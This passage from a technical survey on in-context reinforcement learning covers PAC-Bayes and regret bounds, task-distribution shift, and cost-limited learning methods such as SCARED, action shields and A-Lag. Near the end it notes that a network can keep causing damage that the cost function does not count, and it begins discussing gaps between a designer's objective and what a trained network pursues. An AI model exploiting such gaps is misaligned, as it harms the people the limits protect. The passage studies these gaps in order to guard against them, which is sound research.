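
In many forms of meta-learning, the inner learner also has a limited dataset for each task, and it may fit that dataset better than it fits the task. PAC-Bayes bounds for meta-learning therefore have two penalties, one that shrinks with the number of tasks and one that shrinks with the amount of data per task. If we score an in-context learner on the rewards it earns during each run, we need only the first penalty.

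These bounds add a guarantee for unseen tasks, but only on average over tasks from the same distribution p. They also apply to networks with weights drawn at random from Q, while engineers usually install a single network. To get from this average to a single task M, we still have to divide by p(M), and to get to a different mix of tasks, we still have to multiply by C.

### Why prediction is easier to guarantee than control

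A network that only predicts can have a much better guarantee. The ideal predictor, the mixture P(x), is a sum of terms P(θ)P(x | θ). None of them is negative, so P(x) is at least as large as the term for any one task θ. If we take logarithms and change the sign, we get

$$-\log P(x)\;\le\;-\log P(x\mid\theta)\;-\;\log P(\theta)$$

The left side is the mixture's total log loss. The first term on the right is the total loss of a predictor given the task from the start. The mixture's loss therefore exceeds that predictor's by at most −log P(θ), for every task in its support and for sequences of any length. For a task that had probability 1/1000 in training, the bound is 6.9 nats, which is less than 0.001 nats per symbol over 10,000 symbols. Ortega and colleagues give the bound as an average excess loss per symbol that falls in proportion to 1/t, and add that the mixture's predictions converge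 to those of the true task with probability one.

The limit also grows slowly as the task gets rarer. If the task were a thousand times rarer, the limit would rise only from 6.9 to 13.8 nats, whereas the general bound ε/p(M) would be a thousand times larger.

This guarantee covers only the exact mixture. If the network's total divergence from the mixture averages ε over all training tasks, its average divergence on a task with prior 1/1000 could be up to 1000ε.

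Control has no such general bound. Suppose only one slot machine in a thousand has a live right arm, and the game lasts 998 pulls. Trying the right arm costs half a coin on average if it is dead and gains 499 coins if it is live. At odds of 999 to 1 against a live arm, it isn't quite worth trying. The Bayes-optimal player therefore pulls left throughout and forgoes 499 coins on a live machine. A predictor with the same prior would lose at most 6.9 nats on its rare task.

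The two cases differ because a predictor observes the next symbol whatever it predicted, while a player observes only the results of its own actions. Every symbol is evidence about the task, so a predictor that starts with the wrong belief soon corrects it. The Bayes-optimal player at this machine never collects the evidence that would change its belief, and this is the correct choice given its prior.

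The problem is worse when actions are irreversible. In Hutter's example of two environments with opposite rewards, the first action fixes every later reward at 1 or 0. An agent that considers one environment a thousand times less likely than the other will take the wrong first action there. It discovers its mistake immediately but still loses one unit of reward at every step. Its regret grows with the length of the game, so the prior alone cannot bound it. Regret bounds for control therefore need further assumptions, typically that mistakes are recoverable and that the learner keeps exploring.

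### What regret theory proves about pretrained transformers

Bandit algorithms have regret bounds of this kind. Lin, Bai and Mei, in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, ask when a transformer can inherit one by imitation. The context algorithm collects n independent histories of T steps each, and the network learns to imitate the expert's actions on them. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average total reward of the trained network differs from that of the expert by at most

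$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N\,T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right)$$

Here c is a constant, and 𝒩 measures how many meaningfully different algorithms the network could represent. The term ε_real is the error of the best available weights. "The expert" means the expert's action averaged over the possibilities consistent with the history so far, since the network can't base its actions on information it doesn't have.

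The factor 𝓡 measures how differently the expert and the context algorithm act. It resembles C but compares two algorithms on the same tasks, so it does not account for a change in the tasks. In algorithm distillation the two algorithms are identical and 𝓡 is 1. With optimal-action labels 𝓡 can be very large. For example, if the data come from random play with two arms and the expert always pulls the same arm, 𝓡 doubles with every pull and reaches 1,024 after ten.

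Lin, Bai and Mei also construct transformers that closely approximate three standard algorithms. Two are for linear bandits, in which an arm's average reward depends linearly on known features: LinUCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's estimated reward, and Thompson sampling. The third, UCB-VI, applies the same kind of bonus to tasks with a limited number of states. Combining these constructions with the imitation bound gives regret bounds for the trained network. For a distilled LinUCB, the average regret is of the order

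$$d\sqrt T\,\log T\;+\;T^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N\,T/\delta)}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features. The first term is LinUCB's own regret, which grows more slowly than the number of pulls. The second is the cost of imperfect imitation. In the construction, log 𝒩 grows roughly as T^3.5. If we read the bound literally and ignore constants, logarithms and the number of arms, n has to grow as T^6.5 to keep the second term as small as the first. That is about 10^13 histories for a game of 100 pulls. Laskin and colleagues needed only a few thousand histories in their grid worlds, so the bound establishes that imitation can work in principle but says little about how much data it takes.

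The theorem assumes that the allowed class contains suitable weights, that training finds the weights with the highest likelihood, and that the training tasks are drawn independently from the same prior over which the regret is averaged. Applying the result still requires Markov's inequality for a single task and C for a different mix of tasks.

Several later papers relax other parts of this framework:

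- According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers have extended the imitation guarantee to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Others have trained language models to minimise regret directly, without action labels.
- *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops theory for transformers trained on reward instead of imitation, and shows in experiments that standard reinforcement learning algorithms can find the weights it analyses.
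- *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a regret bound for tasks that change while the learner plays. The bound requires a large enough network and dataset.
- *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) replaces imitated actions with estimates of how much each action is worth, to reduce the need for expert data or optimal-action labels.

One result from the work on regret-minimising training is that, for a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, the weights that minimise a version of the regret loss implement a known algorithm, Follow-the-Regularized-Leader. At each step, this algorithm chooses what would have done best so far, with a penalty that discourages extreme choices. Its standard guarantee holds for every sequence of bounded losses, however unlikely. If we know which algorithm the inner learner runs, we can use that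 algorithm's guarantee, which doesn't depend on the training tasks.

Optimal-action labels don't provide such independence, and they lead to posterior sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) explains that posterior sampling improves because the posterior concentrates on the true task as the context grows. This can happen only if the prior gave the true task some probability.

### Odd arms and even arms

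Laskin and colleagues tested how a change in the mix of tasks affects different kinds of learner, using a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The reward was more likely to be under odd-numbered arms 95 per cent of the time in training, and under even-numbered arms 95 per cent of the time in the test. They distilled a transformer from the histories of the bandit algorithm UCB. For comparison, they trained an RL² network on reward and another transformer on expert data alone.

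The distilled network and RL² both learned reliably on the training mix. On the reversed mix, the distilled network did nearly as well as UCB itself, while RL² failed to learn. The network trained on expert data did better than chance on the training mix but could not learn reliably on either mix. Giving RL² a transformer generally did not help, so architecture probably doesn't explain its failure on the reversed mix.

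A simplified version shows what the density-ratio bound implies. Suppose each machine has exactly one good arm, which pays a coin on every pull, and the other nine never pay. The good arm is odd-numbered with probability 0.95 in training and 0.05 in the test. Every test task was possible in training, but tasks with an even-numbered good arm are 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as common in the test, so C is 19. The table compares three players, each of whom stays with the good arm after finding it.

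| How the player searches | Average coins lost, training mix | Average coins lost, reversed mix | Bound for the reversed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd arms first, then even arms | 2.25 | 6.75 | 42.75 |
| All arms in random order | 4.5 | 4.5 | 85.5 |
| Odd arms only | 6.9 | 95.1 | 100 (the maximum) |

The first player is Bayes-optimal for the training mix. The reversal triples its losses, but it still earns more than 93 coins out of 100. RL²'s failure looks more like that of the third player, which never tries the even arms. In training, this player falls less than five coins short of the optimum, because the even arms matter on only one machine in twenty. Training on average reward provides only a weak incentive to handle those machines well, so a network could score well while doing something on the rare tasks that no ideal learner would do.

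The comparison has limits. Laskin and colleagues modelled their bandit on the one in Duan and colleagues' experiments, where arms give random rewards. A Bayesian player there needs more evidence before it gives up on the odd arms, so the reversal would hurt its results more than it does in the table. Laskin and colleagues compared the networks with UCB and random play, but not with a Bayes-optimal player for the training mix, so we can't tell how much of RL²'s loss came from correctly using the training prior and how much from imperfect training.

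The distilled network had an advantage because UCB's choices don't depend on whether an arm's number is odd or even. UCB starts by trying every arm, so every training history includes pulls of even-numbered arms, including when the good arm is odd-numbered. Given the full history, UCB's next action is also the same under both mixes, so a network can imitate it perfectly without using the 95 per cent regularity.

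This changes what the factor C multiplies. Suppose that on average over the training tasks, the distilled network and UCB would make the same choices throughout a run, except with probability η. On the reversed mix this probability is at most 19η, and a run in which they differ costs at most 100 coins. The network's regret on the reversed mix is therefore at most

$$\text{regret of UCB on the reversed mix}\;+\;19\times 100\,\eta$$

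If η is 1/1000, the second term is 1.9 coins. For the distilled network, C multiplies only the imitation error, and UCB's own regret bound covers the rest. RL² has no source algorithm with its own guarantee, so C multiplies the entire regret.

This benefit comes from imitating an algorithm that ignores the prior, not from imitation alone. A Decision-Pretrained Transformer also imitates, but its labels are the best arms, and 95 per cent of those would be odd-numbered, so it would learn the prior along with the task. However, ignoring the prior makes performance worse on the training mix. In the simplified game, searching in random order loses twice as many coins there as the Bayes-optimal search. An engineer who is confident about the task distribution would have good reason not to accept this loss.

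The experiment tests a single bandit and a shift within the support. Its results are reasonable evidence that a general exploration rule carries over better. But distillation does not guarantee that the network has learned the general rule, and the networks that practised too few Key-to-Door tasks did not learn it.

### Keeping to the training prior, or departing from it

An inner learner can fail on a new task because it sticks too closely to its training prior. In that case, it does what an ideal Bayesian learner would do if the training tasks were the only possible ones. But a network can also depart from that ideal, which can make it worse or better at new tasks.

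Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, reports one failure of each kind. He trained recurrent networks to learn sums of waves from examples, with a new function and 40 examples in each episode. In one experiment the training functions contained only the third, fourth and fifth frequencies. The trained network learned these functions as usual but did not fit functions with other frequencies at all. An ideal Bayesian learner would do the same, because its prior gives other frequencies zero probability, which no number of examples can raise. Better training on the same functions would not correct this, but a wider range of training functions might.

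His other experiment used linear rules, each given by a random matrix. A matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and these factors are called singular values. Within the training range, the network learned large and small factors at almost the same rate, as exact Bayesian inference does. Beyond the 95th percentile of the training distribution, it learned less and less of the full stretch. When Rabinowitz scaled up the training matrices, the point where this began rose roughly in proportion.

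This gradual failure departs from what an ideal Bayesian learner would do, so it can't come from keeping to the prior. The training matrices had normally distributed entries, which makes very large factors rare but not impossible, and the noise was tiny. An ideal learner with this prior would therefore recover even a large factor almost exactly after a few examples. Rabinowitz suggests that one cause may be the network's memory cells saturating when the outputs are too large. Because such tasks are rare in training, handling them badly adds little to the average loss, as with the even arms.

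Departing from the ideal can also be an advantage. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a fixed set of M linear rules and varied M. Each rule was a list w of eight numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The context held up to 16 noisy examples of one rule, and the network had to predict the next output. They compared it with two ideal predictors. The first is Bayes-optimal if the M practised rules are the only ones. It estimates w as a weighted average of the stored rules:

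$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

where E_i is the total squared error of rule i on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The second predictor is ridge regression, which is Bayes-optimal for the entire normal distribution from which the researchers drew the rules. With one number instead of eight, its estimate is Σxy/(Σx² + σ²).

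Suppose the practised rules are y = x and y = −x, and the noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiments. A new task has the rule y = 3x, and the first example is x = 1, y = 3. This example fits y = x better than y = −x, so the stored-rule predictor estimates the slope w as almost exactly 1, and it will still do so after a thousand examples. Ridge regression estimates w as 3/1.25 = 2.4 after the first example and 30/10.25 = 2.93 after ten identical examples.

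With up to about 64 practised rules, the trained transformer matched the stored-rule predictor, so it was optimal on practised rules but poor on new ones. With more rules, it moved from that predictor towards ridge regression and did much better on new rules. The stored-rule predictor would still have achieved a lower training loss, so the transformer became better at new tasks by failing to reach the optimum of its training objective.

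Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 rules (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Below it, additional training sequences for the same rules brought the network closer to the stored-rule predictor, and above it, closer to ridge regression. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, while adding or widening layers raised it. An engineer who adds training data or enlarges the network could therefore make it worse at new tasks if it trains on too few different tasks.

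The bounds earlier in this section do not rule out this success. A new rule is outside the support of the practised set, so the density-ratio bound implies neither success nor failure on it. The PAC-Bayes bound fits this success better, since a network that has not stored its training tasks individually may need much less divergence from its initial distribution.

Gibson and colleagues measured where their transformers switched between retrieving a practised process and using the general method of counting transitions. The general method appeared only above about 94 training processes. The later switch to retrieval took longer as K increased. By extrapolation, they estimate a second threshold at about 7,000, above which they hypothesise that the network keeps the general method indefinitely.

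The lower threshold depends on which method the network learns first. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general method, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made retrieval easier by giving part of the network the identity of the current process, the threshold increased about tenfold. At K = 94, they trained 64 networks that differed only in their random starting points. Some soon learned the general method, while others still had not after 50,000 training steps. Near the threshold, the engineers' choices did not determine which kind of inner learner they got.

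The higher threshold appears to depend on the network's capacity. In a simplified model of the retrieval circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that converts a recognised process into predictions reduced the threshold by a factor of ten. A network with too little capacity to memorise its training tasks may therefore generalise better than a larger one.

An engineer who knows exactly which tasks a network will be given may still do better to train it on a different distribution of tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses a simplified linear-attention model that learns linear rules from examples. The model's error on new tasks depends on a particular measure of alignment between the training and test distributions, and the same measure predicts the performance of ordinary transformers on this problem. In the simplified model,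 training on the test distribution is not always best. This is consistent with the bound Cε, because matching the distributions gives C its lowest possible value, 1, but another training distribution may produce a network with a smaller ε.

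## Safety limits set in training and limits enforced during use

An inner learner with a high average reward may still do damage while it is learning a new task. Engineers may therefore want to impose a limit, such as a maximum number of collisions. The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the environment returns a cost as well as a reward after every action, and the user sets a budget δ for the total cost of an episode. The best policy earns the most reward among those whose expected cost stays within the budget.

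Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, applied this model to networks that learn in context. A network with fixed weights θ plays K episodes of a task that it never met in training. The problem is to find weights that achieve

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}G(\tau_k)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[G_c(\tau_k)\big]\le\delta\ \text{ for every episode }k$$

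where G(τ_k) is the total reward in episode k and G_c(τ_k) is the total cost. The limit applies to every episode, including the first, when the network knows least about the task. The engineers can only influence the network's behaviour through training on other tasks, so this is a direct test of whether a limit imposed at the outer tier binds the inner learner.

The limit applies to the expected cost, so individual runs can exceed it. A robot that has no collisions on nine runs out of ten and 50 on the tenth averages 5 per run, which satisfies a budget of 5.

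### One price for overspending

A standard way to handle such a limit is to penalize the policy for exceeding it. The designer subtracts λ times the excess from the reward, where λ is a weight called a Lagrange multiplier, and raises λ until the policy complies. K episodes have K limits, which would normally require K multipliers. Moeini and colleagues object that this fixes the number of episodes before training starts. If some training runs are shorter, the multipliers for later episodes also get fewer updates, which makes training unstable.

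Their method, SCARED, uses a single multiplier and charges only for episodes that exceed the budget. In its idealised form, it alternates between two updates:

$$\pi\leftarrow\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k G(\tau_k)\Big]-\lambda\sum_k\big[g_k(\pi)\big]_+,\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\big[\lambda+\eta\,\max_k g_k(\pi)\big]_+$$

Here g_k is the expected cost of episode k minus the budget, [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size.

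Suppose an agent takes a risky shortcut with probability x, which gives it an expected reward of 10x and an expected cost of 4x per episode. With a cost budget of 1, the best permitted choice is x = 1/4. The designer subtracts a penalty of λ max(0, 4x − 1) from the reward. While λ is below 2.5, the shortcut adds more reward than penalty, so the agent always takes it, the cost is 4, and λ rises. Once λ exceeds 2.5, the agent chooses x = 1/4, because a higher x would add more penalty than reward and a lower x would lose reward without reducing the penalty. The excess cost is then zero, so λ stops changing. If the penalty were λ(4x − 1), with no cut-off at zero, the agent would jump from x = 1 to x = 0 as λ passed 2.5, and λ would then fall again.

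Theorem 1 of Moeini and colleagues generalises this. It states that the policies at fixed points, where the two updates leave both the policy and the multiplier λ unchanged, are exactly the optimal policies of the constrained problem. The proof first shows that fixed-point policies are optimal. At a fixed point, no episode exceeds the budget, because otherwise λ would rise. Policies within the budget incur no penalty, so a policy that maximises the penalised reward must receive at least as much reward as the best of them. For the converse, the proof shows that a large enough λ removes any gain from exceeding the budget.

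The theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and vary continuously with the policy, that an optimal policy within the budget exists, and that multipliers exist for which the penalised problem has the same optimum as the constrained one. It doesn't show that the updates reach a fixed point. Moeini and colleagues say a full convergence proof is beyond the scope of their work.

### From the theorem to a trained network

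A trained network differs from the policy in the theorem in several ways. The theorem's first update selects the best of all policies, which real training may not find. The theorem also uses expected costs, while the training algorithm uses only the costs of sampled episodes. It penalises a sampled episode if its actual cost exceeded the budget, and it adjusts λ using the largest actual cost in a run. Suppose every episode has an expected cost of 4 and the budget is 5. The largest cost among 50 sampled episodes will often exceed 5 by chance, so λ can keep rising although the network already satisfies the limit. In this respect, the practical algorithm may be more cautious than the ideal one.

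The most important difference is that the limit applies to a new task, but the updates can use only the training tasks. If the expected cost is 0 on half of the training tasks and 2δ on the other half, the average over tasks is within the budget, but every episode on half of the tasks breaks the limit. On a different mix of tasks, the density-ratio bound guarantees only Cδ, not δ. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the network stays within the budget on a user's task, since even a perfect fixed point in training would not establish this.

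### Tests with obstacles in new places

Moeini and colleagues built three groups of test environments:

- SafeDarkRoom is a 9×9 version of the Dark Room grid with 25 invisible obstacles. Each step onto an obstacle costs 1, and reaching the invisible goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.
- SafeDarkMujoco is a continuous version with simulated robots, called Point and Car. The robots have no range sensors, so they can't detect the goal or the obstacles from a distance.
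- SafeVelocity uses two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each task has a different target velocity, and the tests use velocities held out from training.

In the first two groups, the layouts also differ between training and testing. The agent starts in the centre. In training, the probability of an obstacle or goal at distance d from the centre is proportional to e^(−0.5d), so most are nearby. In testing, it is proportional to e^(0.5d), so most are near the edge. Moeini and colleagues argue that this is harder than earlier Dark Room tests, where a new goal often lay between training goals and the network could interpolate.

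They also prove that the two distributions separate completely as the constant, here 0.5, grows without limit. At 0.5, every square is still possible under both distributions, so the shift stays within the support. We calculate that a goal in a given corner of the grid is about ten times as likely in testing as in training. The factors for 25 obstacles multiply, so C is far too large for the density-ratio bound to be useful.

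The network receives its remaining budget as an input, and training uses many budgets. Moeini and colleagues compared SCARED with three other methods. Safe algorithm distillation trains a transformer to imitate the learning histories of a safe reinforcement learning algorithm, here PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a multiplier while it learns. The transformer also receives a target reward and the remaining budget as inputs. The other two methods, SafeMeta and a version of MAML with a cost penalty, keep updating their weights during the test.

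As the context grew, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell in all five environments. Safe distillation showed a similar but weaker pattern in SafeDarkRoom, even though it used about 4 million environment steps, compared with 1 million for SCARED. With the Point and Car robots its reward improved but its cost did not fall, and with Ant its cost rose while its reward fell. SafeMeta earned higher rewards in the velocity tasks but did not reduce its violations, despite updating its weights. When the researchers raised the budget, SCARED earned more reward, and its highest episode costs were close to the budget. They report that nearly all episodes stayed within it.

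Those results are plotted as curves, but in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) later gave average costs for SCARED on versions of the same environments. They also tested SCARED with an added "shield", which adjusts the network's actions during use.

| Environment | Budgets tested | Mean episode cost, SCARED | Mean episode cost, SCARED with shield |
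|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 1 to 15 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Point (from the third episode) | 10 to 50 | 4.00 | 2.99 |
| Car (from the second episode) | 10 to 50 | 2.95 | 2.37 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 to 5 | 1.84 | 0.35 |
| Ant | 0 to 5 | 1.34 | 0.34 |

SCARED's average costs are well below the average budgets, which is good evidence that a limit set in training can carry over to new tasks of this kind. But its costs could still exceed the smallest budgets. In HalfCheetah, for example, the mean cost of 1.84 is above more than a third of the budgets tested. SCARED can also be too cautious. With a budget near 1 in SafeDarkRoom, its total reward over the test episodes stayed below 10, while the shielded version earned more than 40 and stayed within the budget.

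### A check on each action

The shield uses several small networks, called cost critics, to predict the total cost of the rest of the episode after each possible action. If the highest prediction for an action, Q, exceeds the remaining budget, B, the shield multiplies the action's weight by e^(−(Q−B)). For example, if Q is 5 and B is 2, the action keeps about 5 per cent of its original weight, so it becomes unlikely but is still possible.

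For an episode that starts with at least one action whose predicted cost is within the budget, Kwon and colleagues prove that

$$G_c(\tau)-\delta\;\le\;\sum_t\big(\Delta^{\text{sel}}_t+\Delta^{\text{bell}}_t+L\,\varepsilon\big)$$

The first term is the difference between the cost the critics predict for the chosen action and the lowest cost they predict for any available action. The second measures how far the critics' prediction falls short of the next cost plus their own prediction for the rest of the episode. The third covers errors in predicting the network's next internal state. These terms add up over the episode, so an average of 0.1 per step allows the total cost to exceed the limit by 3 over 30 steps. The proof does not guarantee that the terms stay small on a new task, and Kwon and colleagues write that their analysis "does not certify closed-loop safety".

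The shield raised the average reward from 0.62 to 0.90 in SafeDarkRoom and from 248 to 324 in Ant, and reduced cost in both. In HalfCheetah it reduced the reward from 253 to 154. Kwon and colleagues suggest this happened because predictions of the next internal state were least accurate there. With Point and Car, the shielded network initially had higher costs than SCARED alone. It also exceeded the cost budget in some tests where the budget was close to zero, because even a small prediction error can then put it over the limit.

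### A teacher that watches its budget

Safe distillation did poorly in Moeini and colleagues' tests, possibly because of the learning histories it imitated. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the histories of a safe learning algorithm show a policy improving under a fixed cost limit. They don't show how to search for a hidden goal while incurring little cost, or how to behave when little of the budget remains.

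Kwon and colleagues therefore wrote a teacher by hand for each type of environment. Each teacher receives only information that the distilled network will also have. The grid-world teacher searches until it finds the goal. At each square it tries a new move with probability 0.1 + 0.9B/B_max, where B is the remaining budget and B_max is the largest budget in use. Otherwise it waits, at most twice in a row. It never repeats a move that led to a cost. Once it has found the goal, it takes the shortest known path without obstacles. In the running tasks, where costs begin above a hidden speed limit, the teacher gradually speeds up until it incurs a cost. It can locate the limit only by exceeding it, which uses some of the budget.

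The researchers also varied the starting budget between histories. This raised the distilled network's final reward in the grid world by 0.167 and reduced its mean cost by about 0.8, compared with histories that all started with the largest budget. It also improved both measures in HalfCheetah. In the other environments, both reward and cost rose.

A network that imitates this teacher is also trained on its mistakes. Half of the training histories came from a strong version of the teacher, which exceeded its budget in 5 to 13 per cent of episodes, depending on the environment. The rest came from a weaker version, which did so in 5 to 33 per cent. In the grid world, both versions exceeded the budget in about 5 per cent of training episodes, while the distilled network exceeded it in 23 per cent of test episodes. Kwon and colleagues did not run the teacher under the same test conditions, so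 we can't tell how much of this increase comes from imperfect imitation and how much from the shifted layouts.

### Adjusting the price between episodes

Their second proposal, A-Lag (short for action-level Lagrangian), corrects the distilled network during use without changing its weights. An extra output of the network, ĉ, predicts the immediate cost of each action. A-Lag then changes the network's action probabilities from π_θ to

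$$\pi_\lambda(a)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(a)\,e^{-\lambda\,\hat c(a)}$$

The multiplier λ starts at zero in each new task. After each episode, A-Lag updates it according to what the episode actually cost:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\eta\,\frac{G_c(\tau_k)-\delta}{B_{\max}}$$

and keeps the result between 0 and a maximum that the researchers set for each environment using training tasks. SCARED adjusts its multiplier during training and then discards it, while A-Lag continues to adjust one during use.

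Suppose the budget is 5, B_max is 15, η is 1 and the first episode costs 8. Then λ rises from 0 to 0.2. If the network was equally likely to choose either of two actions, with predicted costs of 0 and 2, the probability of the second falls from 0.5 to about 0.4, and the expected predicted cost falls from 1 to about 0.8.

Proposition 1 states that this always works in the same direction. If the context stays the same, then

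$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\lambda}\big[\hat c(a)\big]=-\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_\lambda}\big(\hat c(a)\big)\le 0$$

Raising the multiplier never raises the predicted cost of the next action. This holds in every context, regardless of which tasks the network was trained on.

This is still far from a guarantee that the budget will be kept, as Kwon and colleagues state. Different actions lead to different places, which changes the context. A robot that avoids one step that counts against the budget may enter a corridor where it has to take three. The prediction ĉ covers only the next step and comes from data on the teacher's own actions, so it may be wrong about other actions. A-Lag also makes its correction after the fact, and because λ starts at zero, it has no effect on the first episode.

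The table compares safe distillation with and without A-Lag on new tasks. Both versions learned from the new teacher. The figures are averages over three training runs with different random seeds. In PointGoal and CarGoal, where a robot navigates to a goal, the final reward is the share of episodes in which the robot reaches it.

| Environment | Final reward, without → with | Mean episode cost, without → with | Episodes over budget, without → with |
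|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.894 → 0.832 | 3.85 → 3.45 | 22.9% → 18.0% |
| PointGoal | 0.173 → 0.164 | 10.04 → 9.69 | 13.9% → 13.7% |
| CarGoal | 0.489 → 0.461 | 14.77 → 11.80 | 20.7% → 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 → 218.5 | 3.70 → 3.59 | 12.3% → 15.8% |
| Ant | 350.9 → 286.4 | 5.55 → 4.08 | 35.6% → 18.4% |

A-Lag had a lower mean cost in every environment, but it usually earned less reward, and 14 to 18 per cent of episodes still exceeded the budget. The reduction in cost was also inconsistent, appearing in all three runs only in CarGoal and Ant. When Kwon and colleagues varied the proportion of strong and weak teachers in a smaller dataset, A-Lag had the lower cost in 16 of 25 combinations.

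The network with A-Lag comes from a separate training run, so some of these differences may not be due to the multiplier. To isolate its effect, Kwon and colleagues ran the same network with λ held at zero. The multiplier reduced the share of episodes over budget in all five environments, though barely in PointGoal. It also reduced the mean cost in every environment except Ant, where the mean cost rose from 3.54 to 4.08. Proposition 1 held throughout, so the total cost in Ant rose even though the predicted cost of each action fell for any given context.

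The Ant results also show why the choice of safety measure matters. With A-Lag, about half as many episodes exceeded the budget, but the average excess in those episodes was about 12 instead of 6, so the average across all episodes was nearly the same. In HalfCheetah, more episodes exceeded the budget with A-Lag, but by smaller amounts. A user who fears one serious accident could therefore prefer a different method from a user who wants few violations.

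These numbers are not comparable with SCARED's because Kwon and colleagues used a larger grid with 50 obstacles and a different test procedure. They left SCARED out of their comparison because it trains through live interaction, not from recorded histories. The three safety studies share most of their authors, so independent replication would be valuable.

### Fixing the inner update rule in advance

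A-Lag's multiplier sits outside the network and follows a learning rule that engineers wrote. Engineers can also build a learning rule into the network's layers, as von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) did for language models in *MESANET*. In the earlier regression experiments, training had to find weights that made a linear-attention layer take a gradient step. A MesaNet layer solves the regression problem directly, whatever its weights are.

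For each token in the context (a word or part of a word), the layer computes two vectors, a key k and a value v. It then finds the matrix Φ that best predicts the values from the keys:

$$\hat\Phi_t=\arg\min_{\Phi}\;\tfrac12\sum_{i\le t}\zeta_{ti}\,\lVert v_i-\Phi k_i\rVert^2+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Phi\Lambda\Phi^{\top}\big)$$

The factors ζ can give older tokens less weight, and Λ penalizes large entries in Φ. The layer outputs Φ̂ applied to a third vector, the query. It doesn't need to store every token, because it can compute the solution from two running sums.

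With single numbers instead of vectors, no forgetting and Λ = 0.1, a context that contains the pair (1, 2) twice gives the solution Φ = 4/2.1. For the query 3, the output is 5.7, close to the 6 that the rule "double it" would give. One gradient step of size 0.4, which gave exactly 6 for the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), gives only 2.4 here. A fixed step size suits some contexts better than others, while the least-squares solution is by definition the best fit for each context.

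Training, rather than the rule, determines what the layer fits, because it sets the weights that turn tokens into keys, values and queries, as well as the forgetting factors. Von Oswald and colleagues describe training as discovering the objectives but not the optimiser, and they found that these objectives varied widely within a trained network. A complete MesaNet stacks many such layers with ordinary ones in between, so an optimal solution within each layer does not make the network's final output optimal in any sense.

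The layer requires extra computation during use. It finds its solution iteratively with the conjugate gradient method, and k iterations take roughly k times as much arithmetic as the simplest linear-attention layers. The main experiments used 30 iterations. Stopping once the solution was accurate enough reduced the average to about nine, with equally good performance.

With a billion weights, MesaNet on average predicted text about as well as a transformer at the sequence length used in training, and better than the other recurrent networks tested. On tasks that require recalling information from the context, it scored 41.8 per cent, compared with 40.5 for the best of the other recurrent networks and 52.3 for the transformer. Prescribing the inner rule therefore didn't ruin performance, but the network didn't match everything a transformer learns without one. None of these tests involved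 rewards, costs or budgets.

### What each guarantee covers

| Where the guarantee applies | What it covers | What it does not cover | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective (SCARED) | Fixed points of the ideal updates are optimal and within budget | Whether training reaches one; costs on a new task | Live, costly interaction with many training tasks; possible excess caution |
| Correction during use (A-Lag) | A higher multiplier never raises the predicted cost of the next action in a given context | Total cost; errors in the predictions; the first episode | Usually some reward; needs cost signals during use |
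| Update rule in the architecture (MesaNet) | Each layer fits its context optimally, up to the solver's accuracy | What the layer fits; the network's behaviour as a whole | More computation per token |

The guarantees for A-Lag and MesaNet hold in every context, so they don't weaken by a factor of C when the tasks change. However, they apply only to rules engineers wrote, and those rules operate on quantities the network learned. A-Lag reliably avoids actions with high predicted costs, even where the predictions are wrong, and a MesaNet layer finds the best fit even if the fit isn't useful. The learned quantities still depend on the training tasks, so the distribution shift affects behaviour through them.

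If one accident would be unacceptable, the first episode matters most. A-Lag can't help in that episode, and a shield has to rely on predictions made with almost no context. The network's caution at that point comes mainly from training. If the network will run for many episodes and any harm is small and recoverable, correction during use is more attractive because it responds to what actually happens. Engineers can combine limits set in training with correction during use, as the shielded version of SCARED does. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the program to choose is then the network plus its correction, so engineers should evaluate the two together.

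SCARED, the shield and A-Lag all depend on a cost signal to measure damage. Moeini and colleagues warn that their framework does not eliminate risk when there are unmodelled hazards. If a robot breaks something that the cost function doesn't count, the recorded cost is zero, so a network can keep causing that damage while staying within its cost budget.

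## Whose objective the inner learner pursues

A cost function that leaves out some kinds of damage is only one source of mismatch between what designers want and what a network does. Orseau and Ring note that the utility function defines the best program, but the program need not contain any representation of it. For a network that learns in context, "its objective" could mean any of four things:

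- The designer's objective is what the engineers want the network to achieve in use.
- The training loss is the number that the training algorithm reduces by changing the weights.
- The context reward is the number that the network reads after each of its actions.
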